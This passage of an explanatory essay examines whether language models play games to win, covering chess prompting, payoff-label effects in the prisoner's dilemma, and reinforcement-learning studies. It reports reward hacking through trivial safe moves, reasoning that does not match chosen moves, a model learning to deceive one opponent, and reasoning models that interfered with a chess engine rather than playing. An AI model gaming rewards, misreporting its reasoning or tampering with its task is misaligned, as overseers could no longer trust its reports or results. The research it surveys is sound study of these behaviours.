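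One of Carlini's tests used several thousand puzzles from Lichess. He gave the model each puzzle together with the record of the game it came from, and the model passed only if it found every move of the solution. He then used a program to construct a different legal game that led to the same position. These games are absurd. In one, a player loses the queen to a pawn, then promotes a pawn to a knight and gives the knight away.

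With the absurd histories, the model solved only about half as many puzzles. The history would matter little to a person looking at the board, apart from details such as whether the king may still castle.

Carlini offers two explanations, which also apply to Chess-GPT's weak play after random openings. The model may have predicted weak players, or it may have lost track of the board. Illegal moves and bad moves both counted as failures, so the overall success rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

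Karvonen's skill direction is some evidence for the inference about weak players, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also seems to have been hard to confuse. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) began 73 games with ten random moves and then had the model play on against Stockfish. The model made an illegal move in only two games. But Carlini's constructed games are probably harder to follow, and a model can make legal moves while being wrong about a distant piece.

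A better test would use histories that are strange but contain no blunders, such as games where both sides keep moving their knights out and back. If the model solved the puzzles at its normal rate after such a history, the inference about weak players would be the more likely cause of Carlini's result. Researchers could also ask the model to list the pieces on the board before it moves, and count only the puzzles where the list is right.

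### What the headers change

Many people who played against the model in 2023 believed that naming Carlsen in the headers made it play well. Carlini thought the names and ratings didn't matter much but didn't measure their effect. Acher measured it by changing the headers. His usual headers described a world championship game between Carlsen, rated 2885, and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2812. The altered headers described a game between two invented players, rated 2737 and 2612, at an ordinary tournament in Rennes.

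At a temperature of zero, the model's rating was 1742 with the championship headers and 1752 with the altered ones, counting illegal moves as losses. Raising the temperature to 0.8 lowered the rating to 1519. Acher played only 99 games with the altered headers, so he could easily have missed a difference of 50 points between the two sets. The comparison shows that Carlsen's name isn't necessary for this level of play. It doesn't show how the model would play if the headers gave ratings of 1000, because both sets described very strong players.

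Siu and Istead (2026) came closer to testing this in *UniMaia*, where they compared gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with their own system. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct positions from online games between people and checked how often its move matched the one the person had played. It matched 53.0%, 54.5% and 52.5% of moves in three collections of games when the headers named Carlsen and Kasparov, and 54.0%, 55.5% and 53.7% when the headers gave the players' true ratings and the time limit.

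The model therefore seems to use the ratings in the direction one would expect from a predictor, but they change few of its moves. This is partly because Siu and Istead always took the most probable move, so they couldn't see smaller shifts in the probabilities. The moves in the record are also evidence of the players' skill, so after twenty of them the ratings in the header add little information. If OpenAI's chess data contained few games by weak players, as the company's description of GPT-4's data suggests, the model also had little opportunity to learn how players rated 1000 play.

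The result header is more directly relevant to winning, since it is a simple form of outcome conditioning. No published test seems to have varied only this header. Carlini's header recorded a draw. Both of Acher's recorded a White win, and he doesn't mention changing them when the model played Black.

If he left it unchanged, the model played Black in games whose stated result was a loss for Black. Its rating was 1671 with Black and 1715 with White. That 44-point gap is hardly more than White's first-move advantage would produce, so the stated result probably did little to weaken the model's moves. The formula for outcome conditioning also predicts a small effect, because reasonable moves usually have similar chances of winning.

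The header may also have affected when the model ended games. In 49 games against Stockfish, the model wrote "1-0", the result for a White win, instead of a move, and in 48 of them it was playing Black. Acher checked those 48 positions with Stockfish, which found a forced mate for White in 19 and a White advantage of more than five pawns in another 25, so most of these games were already lost. Like Allie's resignations, these endings make sense as a continuation of human records but not as a way to win.

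### When the opponent plays badly

A model that infers the players' skill from the game record might play badly when its opponent does. The evidence is mixed. When Acher had gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct play an opponent that chose its moves at random, 45 of the 61 games contained no illegal moves, and the model won 44 of those and drew one. Those 45 games averaged about 14 moves. Most of the illegal moves in the other games were notation errors, such as promoting a pawn without naming the new piece.

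The model clearly didn't play as badly as its opponent. But a predictor wouldn't have to, because the headers named a strong player on the model's side and that side's moves were sensible. The test is also easy. Even a beginner usually beats an opponent who moves at random, so the model could have played several hundred rating points below its usual strength without losing a game.

Other models have reportedly drawn most of their games against opponents that moved at random. On LessWrong, one participant suspected that these draws were weak evidence of the models' ability, because random moves make the game record look like a game between people who can't play. Another replied that the prompt had suggested strong play. The models may also have drawn because they lost track of the board, which can leave a model unable to checkmate even when it is a queen ahead.

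A test of gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model of the same period, used human games to avoid the problem of random moves. The model chose markedly better moves when it continued games between players rated at least 1800 than games between players rated below 1400. The simulator view predicts this result, though strong players' positions may also be easier to follow. Carlini's method of reaching one position by two routes would remove that difference in positions.

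### Why chat models played worse

When Acher tested GPT-4, a newer and generally much more capable model, its rating was only about 1300. It made illegal moves in 32% of its games against Stockfish. The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo made illegal moves in 28 of 30 games. Acher told both models that they were top grandmasters playing a serious game, but gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct only headers and moves to continue. He also tried giving gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct explicit instructions to play chess, and found them less effective than the headers and moves alone.

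Acher concluded that training for chat makes a model worse at chess. Slatton had drawn the same conclusion from his failed attempts with GPT-4, in which descriptions of the board and written reasoning didn't help. But the comparison involves different models, whose training data OpenAI hasn't published, and different ways of presenting the game. Acher sent GPT-4 the moves as separate chat messages, a format that almost no chess records in its pre-training data would have used.

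In 2024 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight tested 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was again the only one to do well. A forum summary, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, lists four explanations that Dynomight considered:

- Large base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
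- gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had seen more chess games.
- Some network designs are better suited to chess than others.
- Different types of training data compete with one another.

The first explanation had a weakness from the start. The gap between base and chat models was much smaller in other model families, so tuning could have destroyed little ability in them.

Dynomight's follow-up experiments showed that OpenAI's newer chat models still had much of the ability. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, highlights two prompt changes that made GPT-4o play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One was including three examples of a game record followed by a legal move, and the other was having the model repeat all the moves so far before adding its own.

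Repeating the whole game first probably helps because the new move then comes directly after other moves, as it does in a PGN file. In an ordinary chat, the model has to produce the move at the start of its answer, just after a marker that opens its turn. The repetition also gives the model extra computation before it has to choose. Either way, GPT-4o played better when the prompt made the task more like continuing a game record.

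Tests of gpt-3.5-turbo support the same conclusion. The model played better when the prompt gave the game as a single block of moves than when it gave the moves as alternating chat messages. Fine-tuning it on good moves in each format improved its play in both, but it still played better with the single block.

Acher also tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that continues text in the same way as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It was given the same kind of PGN prompt but still made illegal moves in 72 of 73 games. This suggests that a model needs both a good deal of chess in its training and a prompt that resembles the game records it learned from.

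### The grandmaster prompt

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes the best-known attempt to get a language model to play chess well by telling it to. In the prompt, the user tells ChatGPT that it is a grandmaster playing Black and that its goal is to win as quickly as possible. The user asks for only the next move and supplies the full record of the game before every turn.

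With this prompt, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT beat the weakest level of Stockfish in 22 moves. Against the next level, it was two queens and a rook ahead when it tried to capture its own queen on move 33. Against the third level, it tried to move a rook through its own pawn on move 20. In ordinary conversation without the prompt, it could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 in one game and move 14 in another. Its rating with the prompt was about 1000, according to the post. Another user tried a similar prompt over 19 games on Chess.com and reached a rating of 1402.

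The prompt changes several things at once, so the improvement may not come from telling the model to win. The model receives a role, a goal, a restriction on its answer and, on every turn, the complete record of the game. The post attributes the improvement to the record, and Dynomight's results make that more likely. In later tests of gpt-3.5-turbo, removing a request to play at a rating of 2000 had very little effect, while some apparently trivial changes, such as adding examples of correctly written moves, made a large difference.

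Few of these comparisons measured the quality of play separately from its legality. A model that makes an illegal move on move 8 loses whether or not it is trying to win. The post found a much smaller difference for GPT-4, which could already play legally for a long time without the prompt. We would expect this if the prompt mainly helped the weaker model keep track of the board, but not if it made the model start trying to win.

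### Whether human approval rewards winning

Chat models are also trained to give answers people like, which might make them try their hardest without being told to win. One participant in a LessWrong discussion about OpenAI's GPT-4.5 argued that a base model might need a record of grandmaster games to play well, but that even without one, a model trained on human approval would choose the moves that maximise its chance of winning.

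Another participant replied that this training doesn't maximise the chance of winning. It rewards whatever the raters approve of, and usually includes a term that keeps the model's predictions close to its earlier ones. A rater might mark down illegal moves and otherwise prefer moves that are good but not too good to understand. This stage of training also probably includes very few chess games, since chess has little commercial value, while pre-training data contain many.

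The reply is right about what the training rewards directly, but the first participant's view could still be true indirectly. Raters reward correct answers to questions about mathematics, medicine and programming, and a model might learn from this to give the best answer it can to any request, including a request for a chess move. GPT-4's rating of 1300 in Acher's tests doesn't support this idea, but the chat format may have hidden an effort to win.

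### When the labels matter more than the payoffs

Some of the difficulties with chess disappear in games small enough to describe fully in the prompt. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on such games. They told each model that it was a rational agent whose goal was to maximise its own total payoff over many rounds, then had it play 50 rounds against a copy of itself.

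Their main example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed how they presented the game, and measured how often the first player cooperated when the models had to answer without reasoning first:

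| Presentation | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, same payoffs | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions labelled Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the actions were named Cooperate and Defect. When the actions were named Circle and Square, the models mixed the two, although the structure of the game was the same. The rescaling in the third row doubled every payoff and added one, which leaves the incentives unchanged, so the table doesn't show that the models would cooperate regardless of the payoffs.

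Cooperation by itself is poor evidence that a model ignores its goal. Two players who cooperate for 50 rounds get 150 points each, while two who defect throughout get 50 each. A player who wants a high total over many rounds therefore has a good reason to cooperate with a partner who also cooperates. The larger models also stopped cooperating when they faced Llama-3-8B, which defected from the start.

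The effect of the labels is much stronger evidence, since a player who chose by the payoffs would have no reason to care about them. The small model's results suggest the same thing. It defected when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because texts about that game often describe defection as the rational choice. With a neutral description, its behaviour was erratic. At a temperature of zero, it went from 2% to 100% cooperation on identical payoffs.

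Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then generated 48 games with random payoffs, using only the neutral labels, and checked how close the models came to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Qwen2.5-72B came close in 42% of the games. Llama-3-70B came close in none, even though it was instructed to maximise its payoff and some of the games have one action that always gives a higher payoff.

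To find where the lean towards cooperation comes from, the researchers also read off what Llama-3-8B would have answered after each layer. The answer favoured defection through most of the layers, then swung sharply towards cooperation near the end, and the last layer partly reversed this swing. In the base version of the model, the lean was stronger and the last layer didn't reduce it. This suggests that pre-training produced the lean and instruction tuning weakened it, though the comparison with the base model used an older procedure than the other measurements.

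Asking the models to reason step by step before answering greatly reduced cooperation in the named game. Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting. So a model can follow the associations of a word when it answers immediately, but follow the payoffs, or at least the textbook analysis of them, more closely when it reasons first. All four models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for later ones.

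### Steering chess moves with words

Siu and Istead built UniMaia to make language control chess moves more reliably. They started from a Leela network, which had learned from self-play to find winning moves, and left its weights unchanged. A language model with 3 billion weights reads a description of the game, and added layers use that description to adjust the Leela network's internal activity. They trained the added parts on about 67 million positions from human games, each paired with a description of its game that might include the players' ratings, their titles or the opening.

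The descriptions had a large effect. On positions with varied prompts, the original Leela network matched the human move 39% of the time and UniMaia 56%. When the prompt named an opening, the figures were 50% and 71%. As Siu and Istead raised the rating in the prompt, the move probabilities changed fairly smoothly.

At ratings far below any in the training data, UniMaia partly went back to stronger moves. Siu and Istead attribute this to the underlying Leela network, which plays well unless the added layers push it towards human mistakes. By contrast, a language model trained on human records imitates them by default and may need to be pushed towards strong play.

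UniMaia's responses also depend on wording that shouldn't matter. After the first moves of the Sicilian Defence, "Play the Alapin Sicilian" made the variation's defining pawn move the most likely, but "Open with the Alapin Sicilian" made a knight move more likely. Adding a full stop to a request for the English Opening noticeably changed the probabilities. About a third of the training instructions began with "Play" and none with "Open", so the system works best with phrases like those it was trained on.

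UniMaia was trained only to predict the move a person had played and was never rewarded for winning, so asking it for a grandmaster's moves makes it predict a stronger player's moves. Siu and Istead didn't test prompts that ask it to win or lose on purpose. They did show how easily such a test could go wrong, because a difference in results between two instructions might come from their punctuation.

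### Newer models

Better general ability hasn't automatically brought better chess. In a 2026 ranking of general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 1149 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1119, and both made illegal moves, which showed that they still sometimes lost track of the board. In 2023, Acher estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at about 1750. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the older model was better at this task.

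Newer models also make the original question harder to study. Companies now offer nearly all of their leading models only through a chat interface, and in 2024 Willison already described gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as OpenAI's last completion model. Current models also usually reason before they answer, and their reasoning and training on results may change how they choose moves. To see what a modern model does when it simply continues a game, a researcher needs an open base model.

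### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to give one model the same chess positions with instructions to continue the game, to win it and to lose it. The prompts in existing tests differ in format, in how much of the game record they include or in which model receives them. A clean version would take few resources to run. It would need some positions where the popular move is bad, as in the 70/30 position, and others where the popular move is good. With only the first set, a model that loses on purpose would look just like one that imitates.

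The possible explanations then predict different moves:

| Test | Imitates the players | Does what the prompt asks | Plays to win regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the game, popular move bad | Bad move | Bad move | Good move |
| Told to win, popular move bad | Bad move | Good move | Good move |
| Told to lose, popular move good | Good move | Bad move | Good move |

The record should be in the same format every time, with the new move directly after the old ones, so that only the instruction changes. Researchers would need several wordings of each instruction, and irrelevant instructions of the same length, to rule out effects like those of UniMaia's full stop. Reliably detecting a change from 60% to 70% good moves would require about 350 positions for each instruction.

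They would also have to check separately that the model can distinguish good moves from bad ones, as Everitt and colleagues' method requires. The instruction to lose provides one such check. If the model then reliably picks losing moves in positions where most people wouldn't play them, it must be able to distinguish those moves from good ones.

The most informative version of this experiment would compare a base model with the instruction-tuned model made from it, and have both answer without reasoning first. A base model doesn't treat an instruction as a request, so its prompt should present the aim as part of the document, for example as a note that White was determined to win this game. If both models could identify the good moves when asked directly, but only the tuned model changed its moves to suit the aim, the knowledge would have come from pre-training and the habit of using it on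 request from later training.

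## What training on results adds

Reinforcement learning is the first stage of training that can favour a winning move over a popular one. In the 70/30 position, pre-training favours the losing knight move. But if the training program lets the model play the position out and rewards wins, the model does best by always playing g6.

A higher win rate after training on results doesn't settle whether a model has acquired an aim. The model may win more often because it breaks fewer rules, finds better moves, or makes fuller use of abilities it already had. Only the last would mean that it pursues the win more strongly, and that is the hardest of the three to measure.

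### How a reward changes the model

A common method is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program compares the attempts with one another. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, used it with eight attempts at each starting position. Each attempt gets a weight, called its advantage:

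A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i. At its core, training then lowers this loss:

−Σ A_i log p(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1})

The sum runs over every token the model wrote in all the attempts. It is the next-token loss L, except that the model wrote the text itself and each token is weighted according to how its attempt turned out. Tokens from attempts with below-average results have negative weights, so training makes them less likely.

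Suppose a model plays the 70/30 position eight times as Black. It moves the knight six times and loses all six games. It plays g6 twice, winning one game and losing the other. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The win gets a weight of 2.65 and each of the seven losses gets −0.38.

| Black's move | Results | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
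| Knight to f6 | 6 losses | −2.27 |
| g6 | 1 win, 1 loss | +2.27 |

With a step size of 1, chosen for illustration, these games would raise the probability of g6 from 30% to about 36%.

The lost game with g6 counted against g6, although the move was good. If White had missed the mate once and Black had lost both games with g6, the update would have favoured the knight move. Over many groups these errors average out, because g6 wins six times as often as the knight move.

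If all eight attempts lose, each gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore usually start with a model that already succeeds some of the time. The method also uses the losses, unlike the retraining on wins that Douglas and colleagues analysed.

Two features of GRPO matter for whether the model aims to win. It strengthens any computation that leads to g6, whether the model compares the chances of winning or just acquires a new habit for positions of this kind. It also gives the same weight to every token in an attempt. If the model writes out its reasoning before it moves, a win strengthens that reasoning too, even if it did not affect the move.

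### Better scores from worse moves

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) applies this kind of training to chess. It trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, using a variant of GRPO. The model sees a text diagram of the board and practises four tasks: playing a move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing a piece's legal moves. The correct answers come from a chess engine and the rules of the game.

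For the move-playing task, the researchers recorded how often the move was legal and how it ranked among the legal moves. The best move scores 1 and the worst 0, so random legal moves would average about 0.5.

One early version of the model practised only this task. Reinforcement learning raised its share of legal moves from 34% to 82%, but the average rank of those moves fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Trivial moves, such as pushing an edge pawn or shuffling a rook, rose from 4% to 55% of its moves. These moves are often legal, which makes them a safe way to collect some reward.

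When illegal moves count as 0, this model's average score rose from 0.21 to 0.43, but the quality of its legal moves fell almost to chance. Dionisopoulos and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The training taught the model to follow the rules but apparently little else about chess.

### Good moves with the wrong reasons

The main experiment varied the supervised fine-tuning that the model received before reinforcement learning. One version trained mainly on single best moves. Another trained mainly on best lines, which are sequences of four to six moves by both sides, followed by an estimate of how much the position would change. Each trained on 60 million tokens. A third version trained on both datasets, one after the other.

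All three then trained on the four tasks with rewards. The table shows their results before and after this stage. The last column shows how another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the written reasoning from 1 to 10.

| Fine-tuned mainly on | Legal moves | Average rank of legal moves | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 55% → 98% | 0.62 → 0.82 | 5.0 → 2.2 |
| Best lines | 52% → 93% | 0.60 → 0.75 | 4.9 → 5.1 |
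| Both | 54% → 98% | 0.58 → 0.83 | 5.1 → 4.8 |

These models learned to play better. With illegal moves again counted as 0, the average score of the version trained on both rose from 0.31 to 0.81. Better rule-following alone would have raised it to 0.57, so it accounts for at least half of the gain. Better moves account for most or all of the rest.

The worst-move task is more informative about the model's aims. Rewards raised the version trained on both sets of data from 31% to over 60% at picking the best of five moves, and improved it about as much at picking the worst. The model learned to pick the kind of move specified in the prompt, which is different from learning to prefer winning.

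The version trained on best moves often produced reasoning that didn't fit its choice. In one example, the reasoning covered moving the king to f2 and then activating the rooks, but the answer was a pawn move on the other side of the board. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that this model could find good moves without reasoning but was bad at explaining them, so its reasoning may have been a justification for a move already chosen. GRPO's equal weights would not correct this, because irrelevant reasoning gets full credit whenever the move is good.

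The advantage of best lines is less certain than it looks. In smaller runs with 15 million tokens, the reasoning score fell sharply with both kinds of data. A language model also assigned the scores, and its ratings of how well reasons matched moves correlated at 0.68 with one researcher's ratings and 0.43 with another's. But the example of the pawn move is clear enough without those scores. A model trained this way may write that it is playing for checkmate, but its statement is weak evidence about how it chose its move.

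None of these models practised whole games, and the best of them played poorly against OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect that it played poorly because it had seen too few openings. They also tested it on 600 positions where it could checkmate in one move, set on unusual boards, such as ones with extra pieces. It found the checkmate in 14.8% of them, up from 10.7% before reinforcement learning. The much larger gpt-oss-120b found 78.3%, even though its moves in ordinary positions ranked lower, at 0.66.

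Checkmate wins the game, so a model trained to win would presumably look for it on any board. This model seems to have learned what good moves look like in normal positions. But it may also have misread the strange boards, so the test can't rule out that it was aiming for checkmate but lacked the skill to find it.

### Tic-tac-toe under a microscope

Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can work out the best move in each. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used the game to study what GRPO changes inside a model. They trained three small instruction-tuned models, rewarding them for correct formatting, legal moves and optimal moves. The best of the three, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, went from choosing an optimal move 8% of the time to about 75%.

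The researchers then had the trained and untrained versions of this model play full games against other models, including much larger ones. The untrained version forfeited 121 of its 160 games by giving an illegal or unreadable move, while the trained version forfeited none of its 154. The trained version's moves were optimal 77% of the time, and it drew all 16 games against one of the smaller commercial models.

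The trained version also lost 84 games to stronger models, although a perfect player never loses at tic-tac-toe. If mistakes are independent, a player who is right 77% of the time will make four moves without a mistake in only about a third of games. The most certain gain is again in following the rules. We can't say how much better the trained version's moves were in full games, because the untrained version rarely finished one.

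Nagar and Tan conclude that the training taught the model to rely more heavily on information already explicit in the prompt, and that it didn't produce higher-level reasoning about strategy. They have three main pieces of evidence:

- The model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when it got the board as a diagram of characters and not as a description in words.
- When the researchers rotated or mirrored a board, the model chose the corresponding move only 57% of the time.
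- A probe for the strategic situation, such as having to block or being able to force a win, scored 0.69 before training and 0.68 after it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes could already read whose turn it was and how far the game had gone perfectly before training.

There is convincing evidence from board formats and rotation that the model didn't learn the general rule for winning. A player who had worked out what wins would find the same move on a rotated board. But the model must have learned something fairly general about good moves, not just memorised positions. It did about as well on boards it had never seen, even when training had also left out all their rotations and reflections (71.9%, compared with 72.9% on training boards).

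The probe result is weaker, because Nagar and Tan read the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. If the model works out its strategy while writing, the probe would miss it, as they acknowledge. They also found that the written plans did not always match the board. On one board, the model planned to force a win by making its opponent block on a square that was already taken. Its move still counted as optimal because every available move would lose.

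Reward had therefore made this model much better at tic-tac-toe without making its moves consistently follow from the position.

### Rewarding the win itself

In the studies of chess and tic-tac-toe, a program rewarded individual moves. In a study of social games, He and colleagues rewarded only the result of a whole game, apart from a penalty for unreadable actions. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on three games in which some players have hidden roles. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves secretly kill villagers at night, and every day the players discuss whom to execute and then vote. Many different conversations can lead to a win, so it is hard to reward each move separately.

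The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate the winning players' turns in games between stronger models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model controlled one player, copies of the fine-tuned model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, played the other team. They tested the trained model by having it control a whole team against Gemma in the three training games and three new ones of the same type.

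| Stage | Wins in training games | Wins in unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Strategy guide in the prompt | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| Imitating winners | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Then 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Then 240 steps | 85.6% | 44.7% |

Imitating winners helped a great deal in the games the model had trained on, but made no clear difference in the new ones. Reinforcement learning helped in both. This is some of the best evidence that training on results teaches something about winning that imitating winners doesn't.

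The 54.4% figure is inflated, however, because He and colleagues chose the 180-step version for its results on these same unseen games. When they repeated the training, the model reached 51.4% after 60 steps but fell to 38.1% by step 180. Ten shorter runs, with no such selection, averaged 45.8%. The gain over imitation in unseen games is therefore probably closer to 6 percentage points than to 15.

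Some of what the model learned also depended on its opponent. He and colleagues tested it against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played in training. When the model had to find the hidden players, its win rate rose from 40.8% after imitation to 57.2% after 180 steps. When it played on the hidden side, its win rate against Qwen stayed at 37.5%. Against Gemma, that rate had risen from 51.9% to 74.4%, so the model had apparently learned how to deceive Gemma in particular.

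After reinforcement learning, the villagers in Werewolves all voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 logged games, compared with 15 before, and they won 36 of those 37. Coordinated voting is useful in many games of this type, which would explain why the villagers' gains carried over to a new opponent. Players on the hidden side more often accused people they knew to be innocent, but told fewer outright lies that others could check.

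The decline between 180 and 240 steps is the strongest evidence against a general aim of winning, because the model was still being rewarded for winning during those steps. In Resistance, one of the unseen games, hidden spies have an obvious way to win, which is to sabotage missions by playing a fail card. After 180 steps, the model played one on 98% of missions and won 52 of 60 games as the spies. After 240 steps, it played one on only 60% of missions and won 27 games.

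Part of the decline was a loss of basic competence. Malformed actions in the unseen games rose from 0.6% after imitation to 8.7% after 240 steps, and some of the model's speech stopped making sense. He and colleagues describe this as ordinary overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training games. A model that aimed to win could still overfit, but the result suggests that reward had mostly shaped habits specific to the training games.

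### Learning to search by prediction

A model can also learn to choose winning moves without rewards if the text it predicts records how those moves were found. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind first trained a network of 2.7 billion weights on text about positions in chess and three other games. Each chess example gives a position, some or all of the legal moves with Stockfish's estimate of each move's chance of winning, and the best move. The network learned to write out the evaluations and then the move.

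They then fine-tuned this network on written records of searches. Each record lists the most promising moves in a position, the best replies to each, and so on for up to three levels. It then shows, by working backwards, which first move leads to the best result against good replies. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider and how deep to search. The network writes the whole search in one go and ends with its chosen move.

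The network produced a search of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better as the researchers asked for larger searches. In one position, it first rated a move to d6 highest, but after looking one step further along its top three lines, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

This is still next-token training, and the loss doesn't depend on who wins. But in every record the final choice is the move that the search rated best, so predicting the text well means reproducing that comparison. Unlike ordinary game records, these include the reason for the move. In the 70/30 position, a network trained on such records would probably play g6, because the record would include the mate that follows the knight move. Its choice would then depend on which move wins, and that is one meaning of playing to win.

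Like Ruoss and colleagues' move-value model, the network sometimes failed to finish won games, because its search records didn't distinguish quick wins from slow ones. In the search experiments, Schultz and colleagues dealt with this by stopping a game once either side had a decisive advantage. In their other chess experiments, they instead trained the network to predict which move Stockfish would play.

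Writing out a search doesn't automatically help. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on searches that a program had turned into conversational English. After reinforcement learning, nearly half of that model's moves were trivial, and its legal moves had an average rank of only 0.53. The researchers blame the stock phrases, which they say a model can easily memorise without learning anything about chess. Schultz and colleagues instead used a compact format, and their network was already good at evaluating positions before it learned to search.

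The network played extremely well even without search, reaching a rating of about 2920 in matches against Stockfish and other programs. When a separate program used the network's evaluations to search through 2,000 continuations per move, the rating rose to about 3210. These figures are rough because they come from a scale for fast games, and the version with search could not play that fast.

### Models that reason before they move

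Commercial reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning on many kinds of problem and can also write a long analysis before each move. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) compared 15 of them with 29 models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. Each model played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn, the model could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves.

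| Result, average over models | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost by failing to follow instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |

Much of the gap comes from failures to follow instructions. But in the games that didn't end in such failures, the reasoning models won about 60% and the other models only 2.5%. Some of the other models followed the instructions and still couldn't win. GPT-4o, for example, drew 90% of its games, which mostly ran to the limit of 100 moves per side.

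A lack of ability is a simpler explanation for these draws than GPT-4o not trying to win. Kolasani and colleagues measured move quality for a few models and found that GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't reason first, made a serious blunder on 31.3% of its turns. The reasoning model o4-mini did so on 11.2% of turns at its low setting and 4.2% at medium, where it writes more. The request and presumably the model were the same at both settings, and more reasoning made the moves better.

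These were 2025 models, and even the good ones were weak players. At its low setting, o3 won 90% of its games against the random opponent, but Kolasani and colleagues rated it at only 758 after games against a chess engine.

Comparing one model with its reasoning switched on and off is a better way to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning than comparing different models, which also differ in size, data and how much they write. The ranking site chessbenchllm had such results in mid-November 2026. Its ratings approximate those for slow games on Lichess, and the percentages are the share of moves that were legal at the first attempt.

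| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning set to high |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 175 (90.1% legal) | 1010 (96.2% legal) |
| GPT-5.1 | 487 (96.1% legal) | 1430 (99.7% legal) |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 (97.5% legal) | 1072 (99.7% legal) |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 (93.1% legal) | 378 (97.2% legal) |

Small differences in how often a model attempts illegal moves add up over a whole game. At its rate without reasoning, GPT-5.1 would get through 40 moves without an illegal attempt about 20% of the time. At its rate with reasoning, it would do so about 89% of the time. A program on the site that picks random legal moves has a fixed rating of 400 and has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games. Random moves rarely lead to checkmate, so it probably won most of those games because its opponents failed to move legally.

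Ratings depend on more than the share of legal moves. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was rated well below GPT-5.1, though both had the same share. More reasoning doesn't always help either. GPT-5.5 was rated 523 at its low reasoning setting and 378 at its high one, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true order could be reversed.

Switching reasoning on presumably leaves the model's weights unchanged, so these gains come from ability the model can't use when it has to answer at once. That fits the idea that reinforcement learning helps models use what they know. But the extra text also gives them more computation, and the ratings can't separate the two effects. The ratings also can't show what a model will do when good play isn't enough. In 2025, researchers found that some reasoning models told to beat a strong chess engine interfered with the game instead of playing it.

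### Standings in late 2026

General models have improved quickly at chess. In August 2025, o3 won an exhibition tournament on Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where language models play each other. Chessdom reports that the models received the games as text and had no tools and no checks on whether their moves were legal. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the platform's chess rankings, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), a Google announcement reposted by HKU SPACE.

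In the chessbenchllm ranking from November 2026, a version of Gemini 4 was the strongest language model:

| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, no reasoning | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |

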